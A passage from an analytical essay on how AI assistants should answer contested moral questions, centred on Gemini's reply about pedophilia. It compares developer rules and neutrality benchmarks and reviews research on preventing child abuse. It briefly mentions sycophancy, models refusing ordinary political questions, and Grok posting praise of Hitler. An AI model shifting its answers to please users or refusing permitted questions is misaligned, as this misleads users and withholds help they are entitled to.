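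If the user means the sexual abuse of children, the answer is yes. OpenAI lists child abuse among the severe harms that its models must never facilitate, in a passage that begins by calling human rights paramount, although its rule on moral questions names only genocide and slavery, not abuse. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also requires states to protect children from sexual abuse. The rule against false neutrality leads to the same answer. Gemini opened by saying that the question needed more than a simple yes or no, which is very close to the reply about tall people that OpenAI marks as a violation.

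If the user means only the attraction to minors, the model should follow the evidence on whether people choose it. The model should describe the main views on whether they are to blame for it, without taking a side. OpenAI's absolute ban on sexual content involving minors allows this, because it permits factual, educational discussion without graphic detail.

It is unclear which meaning the user intends. For ambiguous questions, OpenAI advises asking, answering on a stated assumption, or covering both readings. Asking "Which do you mean?" would be a mistake here because it would look like hesitation to condemn abuse. A reply that follows the rules would condemn abuse first and then explain the clinical meaning.

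The rules could have prevented the worst of Gemini's answer. They help much less with the next sentence, where the model must decide how much space to give clinicians who want less stigma and how much to give the public, most of whom don't want less.

### OpenAI's reasons, and the version of October 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company prefers rules to the model's own judgement. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence wouldn't remove the problem, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values.

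The second argument is strong. The first is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI makes a moral judgement whenever it decides which moral questions have a clear answer. It judges, correctly, that slavery does and euthanasia doesn't, but a Catholic bishop might think euthanasia does too. OpenAI can fairly claim that it makes few such judgements and publishes them so that people can object.

The March explanation also covers how users may change the neutrality default. They can alter tone and style implicitly, but only an explicit instruction should override truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". This matters for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want. A user who sounds angry about lenient sentences should be told the same trial result as one who sounds sympathetic.

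OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, if a user asks why judges ignore the proof that punishment never works, the model should correct the premise that such proof exists before discussing judges.

The largest revision came on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a text reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI had also dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". Objectivity remains a strong default. 林 (2026) explained in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升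 AI 倫理* that users and developers may ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess that they want one.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The question about tall people had the same fault a year earlier.

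Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that care in OpenAI's Model Spec now includes "following relevant social and professional norms". This could matter for disputes between experts and the public, because social and professional norms differ on drugs and on attraction to children. The phrase probably concerns behavior, such as a tax adviser keeping a client's affairs private, rather than beliefs. If OpenAI intends it to cover moral opinions, the company will have to decide which norms take priority.

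### Other developers and the US government

Developers differ in how they write such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's detailed specification with Anthropic's practice of training Claude against a "constitution" of principles, and Mowshowitz describes the difference as one between rules of action and an emphasis on character and virtue. (Whether models obey either kind of text is a question for testing, and OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, have released a set of tests for their own.)

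In the new constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to behave somewhat like a judge or civil servant who serves people across deep political divides, so Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on the most heated issues. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic adds that it does not justify false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

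OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what a model should say about itself when it declines to give an opinion. In October 2025, one of OpenAI's approved replies about affirmative action was "I don't have any opinions on that". Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic's approach seems more honest, because a model trained on human judgements usually has leanings that a tester can find, whether or not those count as opinions.

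xAI, Elon Musk's company, went in another direction. The instructions for its Grok chatbot that it published in May 2025 told the model not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". That July it removed a later line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler. Telling a model to distrust authorities doesn't give it a better way to find out what is true. On a clinical question, it may only exchange the errors of specialists for those of the people who argue with them online.

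Developers also measure neutrality, but they define it differently. In November 2025, Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair approaching a political topic from opposite sides, and graded whether both requests got equally good help. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%. Meta reported in April 2025 that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous model, so Meta counted refusing to answer as a fault.

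In October 2025, OpenAI used its own measure to check whether its models expressed political opinions as their own, inflamed a user's emotional language, covered an issue from one side, dismissed the user's viewpoint or refused without good reason. A news article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objected that the company never defined "bias" and had instead measured a set of behaviours. The objection is fair, but measuring behaviours is still useful if people know which ones. A bigger weakness of all these measures is that symmetry doesn't distinguish fairness from false balance. If the evidence supports one side, a model that reports it accurately will treat the sides differently and may score lower.

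The US government set out its own definition of neutrality on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Its examples of bias include the altered historical pictures for which Gemini was criticised, and a model that would not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Spec already gave "Yes" as the approved answer to whether misgendering someone would be acceptable in that case.

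The two principles can conflict over an expert consensus. An agency might buy an assistant that summarises medical guidelines on drug use. A critic could say that the guidelines are themselves ideological, so training a model to follow them breaks the second principle. The developer could reply that leaving them out would break the first. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of dogma and none from the right, so it is a poor guide to what neutrality would require of a less friendly administration.

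### What OpenAI learned from about 1,000 people

If moral defaults can't come only from experts or companies, a developer might ask the public. OpenAI did this for *Collective alignment* (2025), recruiting about 1,000 people who could read English across 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests for which the best behaviour was debatable, with four possible replies to each. Participants ranked the replies, explained their choices and scored the replies against written criteria, all without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

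People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI accepted some changes that participants' answers suggested. OwnYourAI shows the wording before and after one of them, which clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but LLMBase reports that OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work.

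OpenAI defended the first refusal by pointing out that its study captured people's preferences on particular requests, which may not account for wider effects such as mass political persuasion. Clinicians make the same good argument when the public dislikes a prevention policy, since people reacting to a single case may not see the effects across thousands. The argument is also limited in the same way. OpenAI knows more than the public about how campaigns could misuse its product, but not about how much freedom people should give up to prevent it.

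The 80% figure means less than it appears to. Four replies make six pairs, and if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as its remarks on "pairwise preferences" suggest, random guessing would score 50%. Someone who agrees with the model 80% of the time disagrees, on average, on slightly more than one of the six pairs. The ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from preferences the model learned from that data rather than from the Spec's text.

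The survey is even weaker as a measure of majority values. OpenAI chose the requests, left out everyone who couldn't read English, and did not draw a random sample of any country. It never asked participants whether the rules it drafted from their answers matched what they had meant. Participants were ranking replies, so someone who thinks drug use is deeply wrong might still prefer the reply that describes its risks calmly. High agreement on objectivity suggests that people like balanced answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the subjects discussed.

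### What false balance does to readers

The evidence on how balanced answers affect what people believe is better, though most of it comes from studies of news articles. In an experiment published in 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read about the claim that vaccines cause autism, which large studies have refuted. Those who read an article with arguments on both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. Their belief that experts were divided appeared to explain why they were less certain.

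Stating how many experts take each side may not prevent this. In a 2016 study by the psychologist Derek Koehler, all participants saw a complete count of a panel's opinions, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts and had more trouble telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

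Megan Imundo and David Rapp reported in 2022 that clear statements about the weight of the evidence helped readers of falsely balanced material on climate change judge the consensus more accurately. So an assistant that mentions a minority view should explain how much evidence supports it and avoid giving each side a paragraph of equal length.

All of these experiments concerned factual claims. Giving two moral positions equal space isn't false balance merely because most specialists hold one of them. The number of specialists who hold a view isn't evidence about what offenders deserve in the way that trials are evidence about reoffending. When a dispute is partly moral and partly factual, the most likely mistake is to let the moral disagreement make the facts seem disputed too. A reader who sees criminologists and victims' groups given equal space may conclude that the trial result is also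 in doubt.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Nobody really knows" can mean at least three things, and an assistant should make clear which it means.

An assistant may be unsure about a fact. For the prison programme it could say, "The trial followed people for two years, so we don't know whether the effect lasts longer." More research could remove this uncertainty.

An assistant may be unsure about a value. It might say, "I'm not sure how much it matters that people serve the full sentence they deserve." More research won't help much with this kind of uncertainty, although argument might.

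The assistant may also not know whether specialists agree. It could then say, "I know of two guidelines that support this, but no survey of practitioners, so I can't tell you that most of them accept it." People often leave out this uncertainty because writing "experts believe" is easier than explaining how anyone would know what experts believe.

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec covers uncertainty about facts well. OpenAI tells the model to express uncertainty whenever that uncertainty should affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and a hedged right answer above no answer. By that ranking, a hedged condemnation of child abuse is correct but worse than a confident one. OpenAI lists several causes of uncertainty, such as missing knowledge, outdated information and unpredictable events, but not doubt about values. When a user asks for an opinion,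 the model should instead present its reply as "inherently subjective".

The label "subjective" suits matters of taste, such as whether anchovy ice cream is good, but it fits moral questions badly. Calling a judgement about punishment subjective implies that nobody could be mistaken about it, which is a disputed philosophical position, so it isn't neutral. An assistant that says "I'm not sure" leaves open the possibility that there is an answer and lets the user know that an argument might change its view.

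How much trust an assistant loses by admitting doubt may depend on how it states the doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, and published the results in 2020. Giving a number with a range around it lowered trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. On this evidence, "between 17 and 83 fewer reoffenders per 1,000" may lower trust less than "probably fewer, but it's uncertain". Under OpenAI's Spec, however, the model should avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless someone requests them, and use conversational phrases such as "I think".

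The type of uncertainty also matters. In a 2020 review of 48 experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, tended to have neutral or positive effects on audiences, while reports that experts disagreed tended to have negative ones. An assistant still shouldn't hide expert disagreement, but it has good reason to check that the disagreement is real before mentioning it.

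Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and let some of them see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The loss of trust helped because people had been trusting wrong answers. None of these studies tested doubt about values, so people may not respond as well to "I'm not sure this is wrong".

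### The reoffending programme under moral uncertainty

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that people can handle doubt about values much as they handle doubt about facts. They say that when the amounts of value moral theories assign to the options can be compared across theories, a person should multiply the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is right, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. They call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

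Suppose someone judging the prison programme thinks there is a 60% chance that only harm matters morally, and a 40% chance that only giving people the punishment they deserve matters. If only harm matters, the programme is better by 50 avoided reoffenders per 1,000 people. If only deserved punishment matters, it is worse by 1,000 sentences that were too short.

The sum needs one more number, which is how bad one shortened sentence is compared with one reoffender. Call it *x*. The programme's expected advantage, counted in reoffenders, is then

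0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 1,000 × *x* = 30 − 400*x*.

The programme comes out ahead by 10 if a shortened sentence is one-twentieth as bad as a reoffender (*x* = 0.05), and behind by 10 if it is one-tenth as bad (*x* = 0.1). The trial and the person's confidence in each view are the same in both cases. The break-even point is *x* = 0.075, so the programme comes out ahead only if one reoffender counts for more than about 13 shortened sentences.

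| Confidence in the harm view | The programme wins if one reoffender outweighs |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 20 shortened sentences |
| 60% | more than 13 shortened sentences |
| 80% | more than 5 shortened sentences |
| 90% | more than 2 shortened sentences |

The trial's confidence interval ran from 17 to 83 fewer reoffenders, so at 60% confidence in the harm view, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 39 shortened sentences down to about 8. A larger trial would narrow that range, but no trial could reveal the exchange rate, which is how many shortened sentences are as bad as one new crime. A criminologist can estimate the 50 fewer reoffenders, and a clinician can explain why the therapy worked, but neither has professional knowledge of the exchange rate.

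For cases where moral theories share no common unit, MacAskill and his co-authors suggest rescaling the theories so that their values have the same spread and neither counts for more just because it uses bigger numbers. With only these two options, the method favours whichever view the person thinks more likely. Someone 60% confident in the view that supports the programme would therefore approve it whether it stopped 50 people from reoffending or 5. The method needs no exchange rate, but it ignores the trial result.

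A different problem arises if the desert view holds that no gain in safety could justify an undeserved reduction. Then *x* is infinite, and even a 1% chance that the view is right is enough to rule out the reduction. The paper calls this fanaticism and admits that it is a difficulty. Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject the whole approach. They argue that what a person ought to do depends on what is actually right, not on how confident they are in each moral view. Their objection is strongest where the answer is plain. For example, a man who is 10% unsure whether abusing a child is wrong does not need to weigh probabilities to decide whether to do it.

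An assistant shouldn't invent a value for *x* and report the result, because a precise number would make a moral choice look like an empirical finding. It can instead ask the user, "How many people leaving prison a few months early would be as bad as one more person committing a crime?" Someone who answers "two or three" has good reason to oppose the programme unless they are very confident that only harm matters. Someone who answers "a hundred" has good reason to support it unless they are nearly certain that desert is what counts. A user who finds the question offensive probably thinks that desert can't be traded for safety, and the assistant can then discuss that belief with them.

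## Attraction to children and the prevention of abuse

Research can test most of what Gemini told McCormick in 2024, though no trial can settle how to weigh safety against what people deserve. The reply contained three factual claims: that people do not choose to be attracted to children, that many people with this attraction never harm a child, and that stigma discourages them from seeking help. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

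### Whether people choose the attraction

People with the attraction usually say they discovered it young. Landgren, Malki and colleagues asked 52 Swedish men with pedophilic disorder when they first noticed it (*Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*, 2020). The median age was 16, and four of the men said it had always been there. Many would like to be rid of it. Chronos, Jahnke and Blagden's review of 40 studies (*The Treatment Needs and Experiences of Pedohebephiles*, 2024) mentions a group of 26 outpatients who all wanted to change their attraction to some degree.

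Researchers have not established what causes attraction to children. Accounts of how it began rely on the memories of people who have a reason to say they couldn't help it. Still, there is little evidence that anyone develops the attraction deliberately, so an assistant can say that people do not appear to choose it.

A person's choices may affect how strongly they are attracted to children. *Formal help-seeking among community-based Czech individuals with sexual interest in minors* (Martinec Nováková, Krejčová and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that looking at sexual images of children makes the interest stronger. If so, a man who did not choose the attraction may still be responsible for strengthening it.

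### How many people with the attraction abuse children

Anyone who admits to abusing a child risks prison, so most estimates come from people who volunteer information anonymously. Beier, von Heyden and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the ‘Dunkelfeld’*, cite a study of more than 4,100 users of a self-help app called Troubled Desire. Among users who reported a sexual interest in children, 41.5% said they had abused a child at some time, and 72.8% said they had used sexual images of children. By their own account, more than half had not abused a child themselves, but at most 27.2% had done neither.

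The images record the abuse of real children, who suffer further because strangers keep viewing the images. This matters because Gemini's phrase was "never harm a child". Based on this evidence, that claim is true of far fewer people if it covers viewing images as well as direct abuse.

However, a self-help app may attract a higher proportion of offenders than a random sample would contain. Salter, Whitten and colleagues (2026), in *A Descriptive Study of the Attitudes, Characteristics and Behaviours*, surveyed 4,918 men in Australia, Britain and the United States and found that having offended was a key reason for wanting help. The results also depend on how the attraction is defined. Salter and colleagues counted 642 of the men (13%) as having a sexual interest in children, but they included any man who said that the youngest age he typically found attractive was 15. Estimates of attraction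 to prepubescent children are much lower, at up to 1% of men.

Some researchers stress that attraction and behaviour are only weakly correlated. Martinec Nováková and colleagues cite one online sample in which the correlation was 0.275, and another in which it was below 0.1. That sounds reassuring, but a weak correlation is compatible with a large difference in risk when both the attraction and the offence are rare. Suppose that 1% of men have the attraction, and that they commit half of the offences that lead to conviction, which is roughly the share that Landgren and colleagues give for prosecuted offenders. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that courts convict one man in 1,000 of abusing a child. Among a million men, the numbers would be:

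| | Convicted | Not convicted | Share convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the attraction | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Other men | 500 | 989,500 | 0.05% |

The correlation in this table is only 0.16, yet men with the attraction are about 99 times as likely as other men to have a conviction. But 95% of men with the attraction have no conviction, and half of the convicted men do not have the attraction. The 5% with a conviction is not an estimate of how many men with the attraction abuse children, because Landgren and colleagues estimate that about 1% of abusers are prosecuted.

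An assistant can say that some people who are attracted to children never abuse a child. It should add that the attraction raises the risk of abuse, and that nobody has a reliable figure for how many people act on it.

### Whether stigma keeps people from help

People attracted to children often say that fear has kept them away from therapists. *Stigma processes, psychological distress, and attitudes toward seeking treatment among pedohebephilic people* (Jahnke, McPhail and colleagues, 2024) describes frequent concerns that a clinician might reject them or report them to the authorities without good reason. A man who used a British live-chat service wrote, "I never asked for help because I was too scared." Of the 40 studies in the review by Chronos and colleagues, 22 were qualitative, meaning they relied on interviews or written accounts like this one. Such accounts show that fear stops some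 people from seeking help, but not how many, or whether those people would seek it if the public were less hostile.

Questionnaire studies have mostly failed to find the expected link between stigma and reluctance to seek help. One earlier survey found a correlation of −0.04 between feelings of shame and having sought help, which is practically zero. Another found that people who had absorbed more of the stigma were more motivated to seek treatment.

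Jahnke and colleagues tried to explain these results by measuring three kinds of stigma separately in 283 people. Those who expected a therapist to react badly had more negative attitudes to treatment, while those who expected rejection from people in general did not differ from the others. Those who had come to believe the bad things people say about them had more positive attitudes, perhaps because they felt a greater need for help. A single survey cannot establish the cause of these differences, and this one measured attitudes to treatment, not whether anyone attended it.

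The participants also came from online forums for people attracted to children, whose members might have political reasons to blame stigma for their troubles. But that bias should have produced a link between general stigma and avoiding treatment, and the survey found none.

The Czech study by Martinec Nováková and colleagues recruited 97 adults from ordinary survey panels instead. Those who had never sought professional help tended not to think their concerns were urgent. Only nine of the 97 listed shame and stigma among their concerns, and seven listed reducing the attraction. Many people apparently don't see a therapist because they don't think they have a problem to solve.

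The evidence therefore best supports a narrow version of Gemini's third claim, that fear of how a therapist will react puts some people off seeking help. Therapists could reduce that fear through training and by telling clients at the start what they would have to report. The law matters too, since Swedish professionals must report suspected child abuse even if that breaks confidentiality, while in Germany participants in treatment can disclose past offences without legal consequences. None of this requires the public to think better of the attraction, so the case for reducing public stigma needs a further argument.

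### The German Dunkelfeld programme

Getting people into treatment protects children only if the treatment works. The best-known programme is the Prevention Project Dunkelfeld, which opened in Berlin in 2005. "Dunkelfeld", or "dark field", refers to offences that never reach the authorities. The project offers anonymous therapy to people attracted to children who are not under investigation, whether or not they have offended. Therapists try to help them control their behaviour but do not try to change the attraction.

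The programme's first evaluation compared 56 treated men with 22 who were still waiting for treatment. According to *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy* (2024), the protocol for a Swedish trial, the results suggested improvements in several risk factors, such as attitudes that excuse abuse, but critics challenged the statistics. Andreas Mokros and Rainer Banse reanalysed the data in 2019 and found no good evidence that the treated men had improved more than those waiting. This comparison matters because people can improve while they wait. The programme's researchers later acknowledged that evidence of a specific treatment effect was missing.

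Those researchers interviewed 56 of 110 eligible former patients, all men, on average about six years after therapy (Beier, Nentzl and colleagues, 2024, *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*). Two of the 26 men who had abused a child before said they had done so again (7.7%), and none of the other 30 reported abusing a child. But 89.1% of the men who had used abuse images before were still using them or had returned to them, though they reported using less severe material.

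With only 26 men in the study, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.7% figure runs from about 2% to 24%. The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know what these men would have done without therapy.

König (2025), in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach*, went further, pointing out that 48 of the 56 men reported new or continuing sexual misconduct of some kind, and that the study had lost contact with most of the people who completed treatment. Those who cut contact may well have behaved worse than those who stayed. He also said the therapy might do harm, because a meta-analysis of convicted offenders had found more reoffending when therapists gave risk-focused treatment to people at low risk. König wanted researchers to check criminal records, which the programme's anonymity prevents.

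Beier and colleagues replied in 2025 that criminal records would miss nearly all of the offending the men had described. They are right, but König is also right that self-reports without a comparison group cannot show whether therapy helped or harmed. A randomised trial that asks both the treatment and comparison groups about offences would address much of the dispute. An outside evaluation of the German programme, running from 2018 to 2026, includes such a trial.

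### Trials of medication and online therapy

In a Swedish trial, Landgren and colleagues tested degarelix, a prostate cancer drug that rapidly suppresses testosterone. They randomly assigned 26 men to the drug and 26 to a placebo, and neither the men nor their assessors knew who had received which. The main outcome was a risk score from 0 to 15. After two weeks, it had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 with the drug and from 7.8 to 6.6 with the placebo, a drop 1.8 points larger with the drug.

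Landgren and colleagues concluded that the drug reduced the risk of committing child sexual abuse, but they measured that risk only with a score they had built from risk factors for reoffending. No validated measure existed for men without convictions. The drug clearly lowered two of the score's five parts, the strength of the disorder and sexual preoccupation. It had no clear effect on empathy, self-control or the men's own rating of what they might do. Most of the men on the drug also reported unwanted physical effects. The trial is good evidence that the drug reduces sexual drive, but only indirect evidence that it protects children.

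A trial of Prevent It, an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, came closer to measuring an offence. Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet recruited 160 users of abuse images from forums on the Darknet, a hidden part of the internet, and assigned half to the course and half to a placebo. They asked participants how much time they had spent viewing the images in the past week. Viewing time fell more in the therapy group, but the effect was small (0.18 standard deviations). If viewing time followed a bell curve, the average person in therapy would have spent less time viewing than about 57% of people in the placebo group, compared with 50% if the therapy had no effect. Many participants dropped out.

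A second online course did not show the same benefit. In *Effectiveness of a web-based intervention for individuals who committed sexual offenses*, Fromberger, Schröder and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 369 people under supervision in Germany after convictions for abuse or image offences to a course on risk factors or one on healthy living. They could analyse 213 of them, and the two groups' risk scores did not differ significantly afterwards. The trial may have missed an effect, because participants knew that their supervision officers could read the answers that made up the main score. That gave them a reason to look harmless from the start, which would leave little room for their scores to improve. The researchers plan to check records of new offences in 2030, but they already advise against using the course without reworking it.

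More evidence exists on people who have already been convicted. Fromberger and colleagues cite a summary of 21 meta-analyses that found an odds ratio of 0.67 for reoffending after treatment. If 15% of untreated people reoffended, about 11% of treated people would. But better studies found smaller effects, and the Swedish protocol says there is no firm evidence that psychological treatment reduces reoffending among people who have abused children in particular. For programmes that try to reach people before a conviction, Fromberger and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found five publications, none of high quality.

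An assistant should therefore not tell a user that therapy prevents abuse. It can say that specialist help exists, that some treatments have reduced risk factors or the viewing of abuse images, and that nobody has yet shown how many children these treatments protect.

### Helplines and the reThink chatbot

Most people who contact a helpline about their own behaviour do so late. Gregg, Kalebic and colleagues (2026), in *First Evaluation of a Novel Live-Chat Service for Preventing Child Sexual Abuse*, studied Stop It Now, a British helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity. They compared 104 people who used its new live chat in late 2020 with 985 who had phoned in the same months of 2018. Among those worried about their own behaviour, 82% of callers said the police were already involved, compared with 49% of chat users.

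A chat service may therefore reach people earlier, although much of the difference was because chat users were younger. The researchers, some of whom work for the charity, did not know whether anyone offended later. Most people used the chat only once. Some who returned described struggling with who they were, and a few were suicidal, which is a reason to offer help whether or not that help reduces offending.

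The same charity helped to create reThink, a chatbot that appeared on Pornhub's British site from March 2022. When someone searched for a term associated with sexual images of children, the chatbot opened alongside a warning that had been running for a year. Unlike an AI assistant, it used only prewritten replies. It told people that such images were illegal and directed them to Stop It Now.

Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) found in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that the site displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times in 18 months. People asked it for information about help 1,656 times, or about once for every 1,700 displays. They clicked through to the charity's website 490 times, and 46 people called or messaged the helpline at least 68 times in total. The chatbot did very little to get people into counselling, given how often it was displayed.

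As a deterrent, it and the warning may have achieved more. Searches for abuse images on the site fell over the period. Smith (2024), in *Chatbots and warning messages*, the charity's own account, adds that in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, one was enough to end such searches, and that searches rose when the project switched the chatbot off for 28 days. The evidence has several gaps:

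- The researchers had no figures from before the first warnings, so they could not measure the whole effect.
- The project had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off, which makes the later rise harder to interpret.
- A session is not a person. In its press statement, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation turned the 82% of sessions into 82% of users, but one user could account for several sessions.
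- Someone who stopped searching on Pornhub could have continued elsewhere, and the evaluation did not follow people to other sites.

### What the public may be reacting to

Surveys have found extreme hostility toward people who are attracted to children, including those who have never acted on it. In two surveys published in 2015, Sara Jahnke and colleagues questioned 854 people in two German cities and 201 English speakers online. Fourteen percent of the German respondents and 28% of the online respondents agreed that people with a dominant sexual interest in children would be better off dead even if they had never committed a crime. Respondents also reacted more negatively to this group than to people who abuse alcohol or have antisocial tendencies. Neither survey used a random national sample, so the percentages are rough estimates of public opinion.

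Some of this hostility responds to a real risk. In the illustration above, men with the attraction were far more likely than others to have abused a child, and a parent can't tell which of them will. A parent who learns that a babysitter has the attraction should find another babysitter, even if he has never touched a child and never would, because losing an evening's pay is a much smaller harm than abuse that could ruin a child's life. The parent can take this precaution without thinking him evil.

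People may also feel that sympathy for men with the attraction takes sympathy away from abused children. Someone whose abuser received years of patient understanding, while nobody believed her, could reasonably object to an answer with four paragraphs on the struggles of men with the attraction. Research on prevention can't show she is mistaken, because her objection is about who deserves attention first. An assistant can address it by starting with the wrong done to children.

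But neither the risk nor loyalty to victims justifies wishing death on someone who has harmed nobody. If a user says such people should be shot, the assistant can share the user's concern for children and still say that this would be wrong.

### Specialists' disputes over terms

Specialists also disagree with one another, most bitterly over the phrase "minor-attracted persons", which Gemini used. Farmer, Salter and Woodlock (2024), in *A Review of Academic Use of the Term "Minor Attracted Persons"*, examined 30 papers from 2015 to 2023. They trace the phrase to a 1998 message board where some users promoted the sexual abuse of boys. They argue that researchers who adopted it also adopted the idea that people with the attraction are an oppressed minority, and too rarely asked how recruiting from such forums might bias their results. They also argue that stigma against the impulse to abuse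 helps deter abuse.

The point about recruitment is sound and applies to much of the research on stigma. The history of the phrase is weaker evidence, because people can use a term with an ugly origin without sharing its inventors' aims. The claim about deterrence needs separate evidence, because a review of how scholars write cannot show whether stigma prevents abuse, just as interviews cannot show that it causes abuse.

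Those who use the phrase say it is neutral and more accurate, because many people take "pedophile" to mean "child abuser". The dispute became public in 2021, when the criminologist Allyn Walker said in an interview that "there is no morality or immorality attached to attraction to anyone", because nobody can control it. After an outcry, Walker left Old Dominion University when their contract ended. Elizabeth Letourneau, a professor who studies the prevention of child sexual abuse, and the journalist Luke Malone defended Walker in *The Washington Post*, arguing that stigma may limit access to help. Walker is probably right that people can't control whom they are attracted to, but the statement also relies on the moral principle that people aren't to blame for what they can't control, which criminology can't establish.

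Some researchers who favour less stigma also avoid the phrase. Chronos and colleagues rejected it for their review because "minor" can include physically mature teenagers. An assistant has the same reason to avoid it, and "people who are sexually attracted to children" is plain enough for everyone to understand.

The American Psychiatric Association faced a similar problem in 2013. It wrote in the new edition of its manual that people who had the attraction but had neither acted on it nor suffered from it had a "pedophilic sexual orientation". After protests, the association announced in October that this was an error and the text should read "sexual interest". It added that it supported prosecuting abusers and developing treatments to prevent abuse.

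Some researchers had used "orientation" to mean a lasting pattern of attraction that begins early and that people don't choose, and the evidence for such a pattern was the same after the association's correction as before it. But to most readers, the word also suggests something that society should accept, as it has come to accept homosexuality. The comparison fails on the most important point, because children, unlike adults, cannot consent to sex. An assistant should use the corrected wording but should not cite the correction as proof that people choose the attraction.

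### The dispute over child-like dolls

Specialists disagree even more about sex dolls that resemble children, with almost no evidence to settle the question. Some think the dolls could be an outlet that keeps people from harming a child. Others expect them to weaken inhibitions and make abuse seem normal. *Child-like sex dolls* (Desbuleux and Fuss, 2024) found only a handful of studies, all of which relied on what users said about themselves at one point in time. In one study, among people attracted to children, doll owners reported less inclination towards abuse than non-owners and about as much past offending. But people who buy dolls may differ from those who don't in many other ways, and owners who want the dolls to stay legal have a reason to describe them as harmless.

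Desbuleux and Fuss criticize bans on childlike sex dolls and write that current data do not indicate a higher risk of abuse. That is accurate, but data this weak would probably not reveal a higher risk if there were one. Legislators have had to decide without good evidence. Australia banned possession in 2019, Germany banned the dolls in 2021, and Denmark followed in 2022. Britain prohibits importing and selling them but not owning them.

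The philosophers whom Desbuleux and Fuss discuss disagree about what to do in the meantime. Litska Strikwerda would ban the dolls unless someone shows that they protect children. John Danaher is more open to trying new technologies before prohibiting them, though he accepts that some acts may be wrong whatever their effects. A mistaken ban may take away an outlet that would have kept some people from committing abuse, while mistakenly allowing the dolls may lead to children being harmed. An assistant asked about this should say that nobody knows which is more likely, state the law where the user lives, and avoid calling either side's prediction a finding.

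### An answer to McCormick's question

An assistant that gets the question "Is pedophilia wrong?" with no other context could reply:

> Sexually abusing a child is always wrong, and so is looking at sexual images of children. It is never the child's fault. Clinicians also use "pedophilia" to mean the attraction alone. People don't seem to choose this attraction, and some who have it never abuse a child, but it raises the risk. Nobody knows exactly how many act on it. People disagree about whether anyone can be blamed for a feeling they didn't choose, but anyone who has this attraction is still responsible for not acting on it. If you're worried about your own thoughts or behaviour, or someone else's, Stop It Now offers anonymous advice. If a child is in danger now, it's important to call the police.

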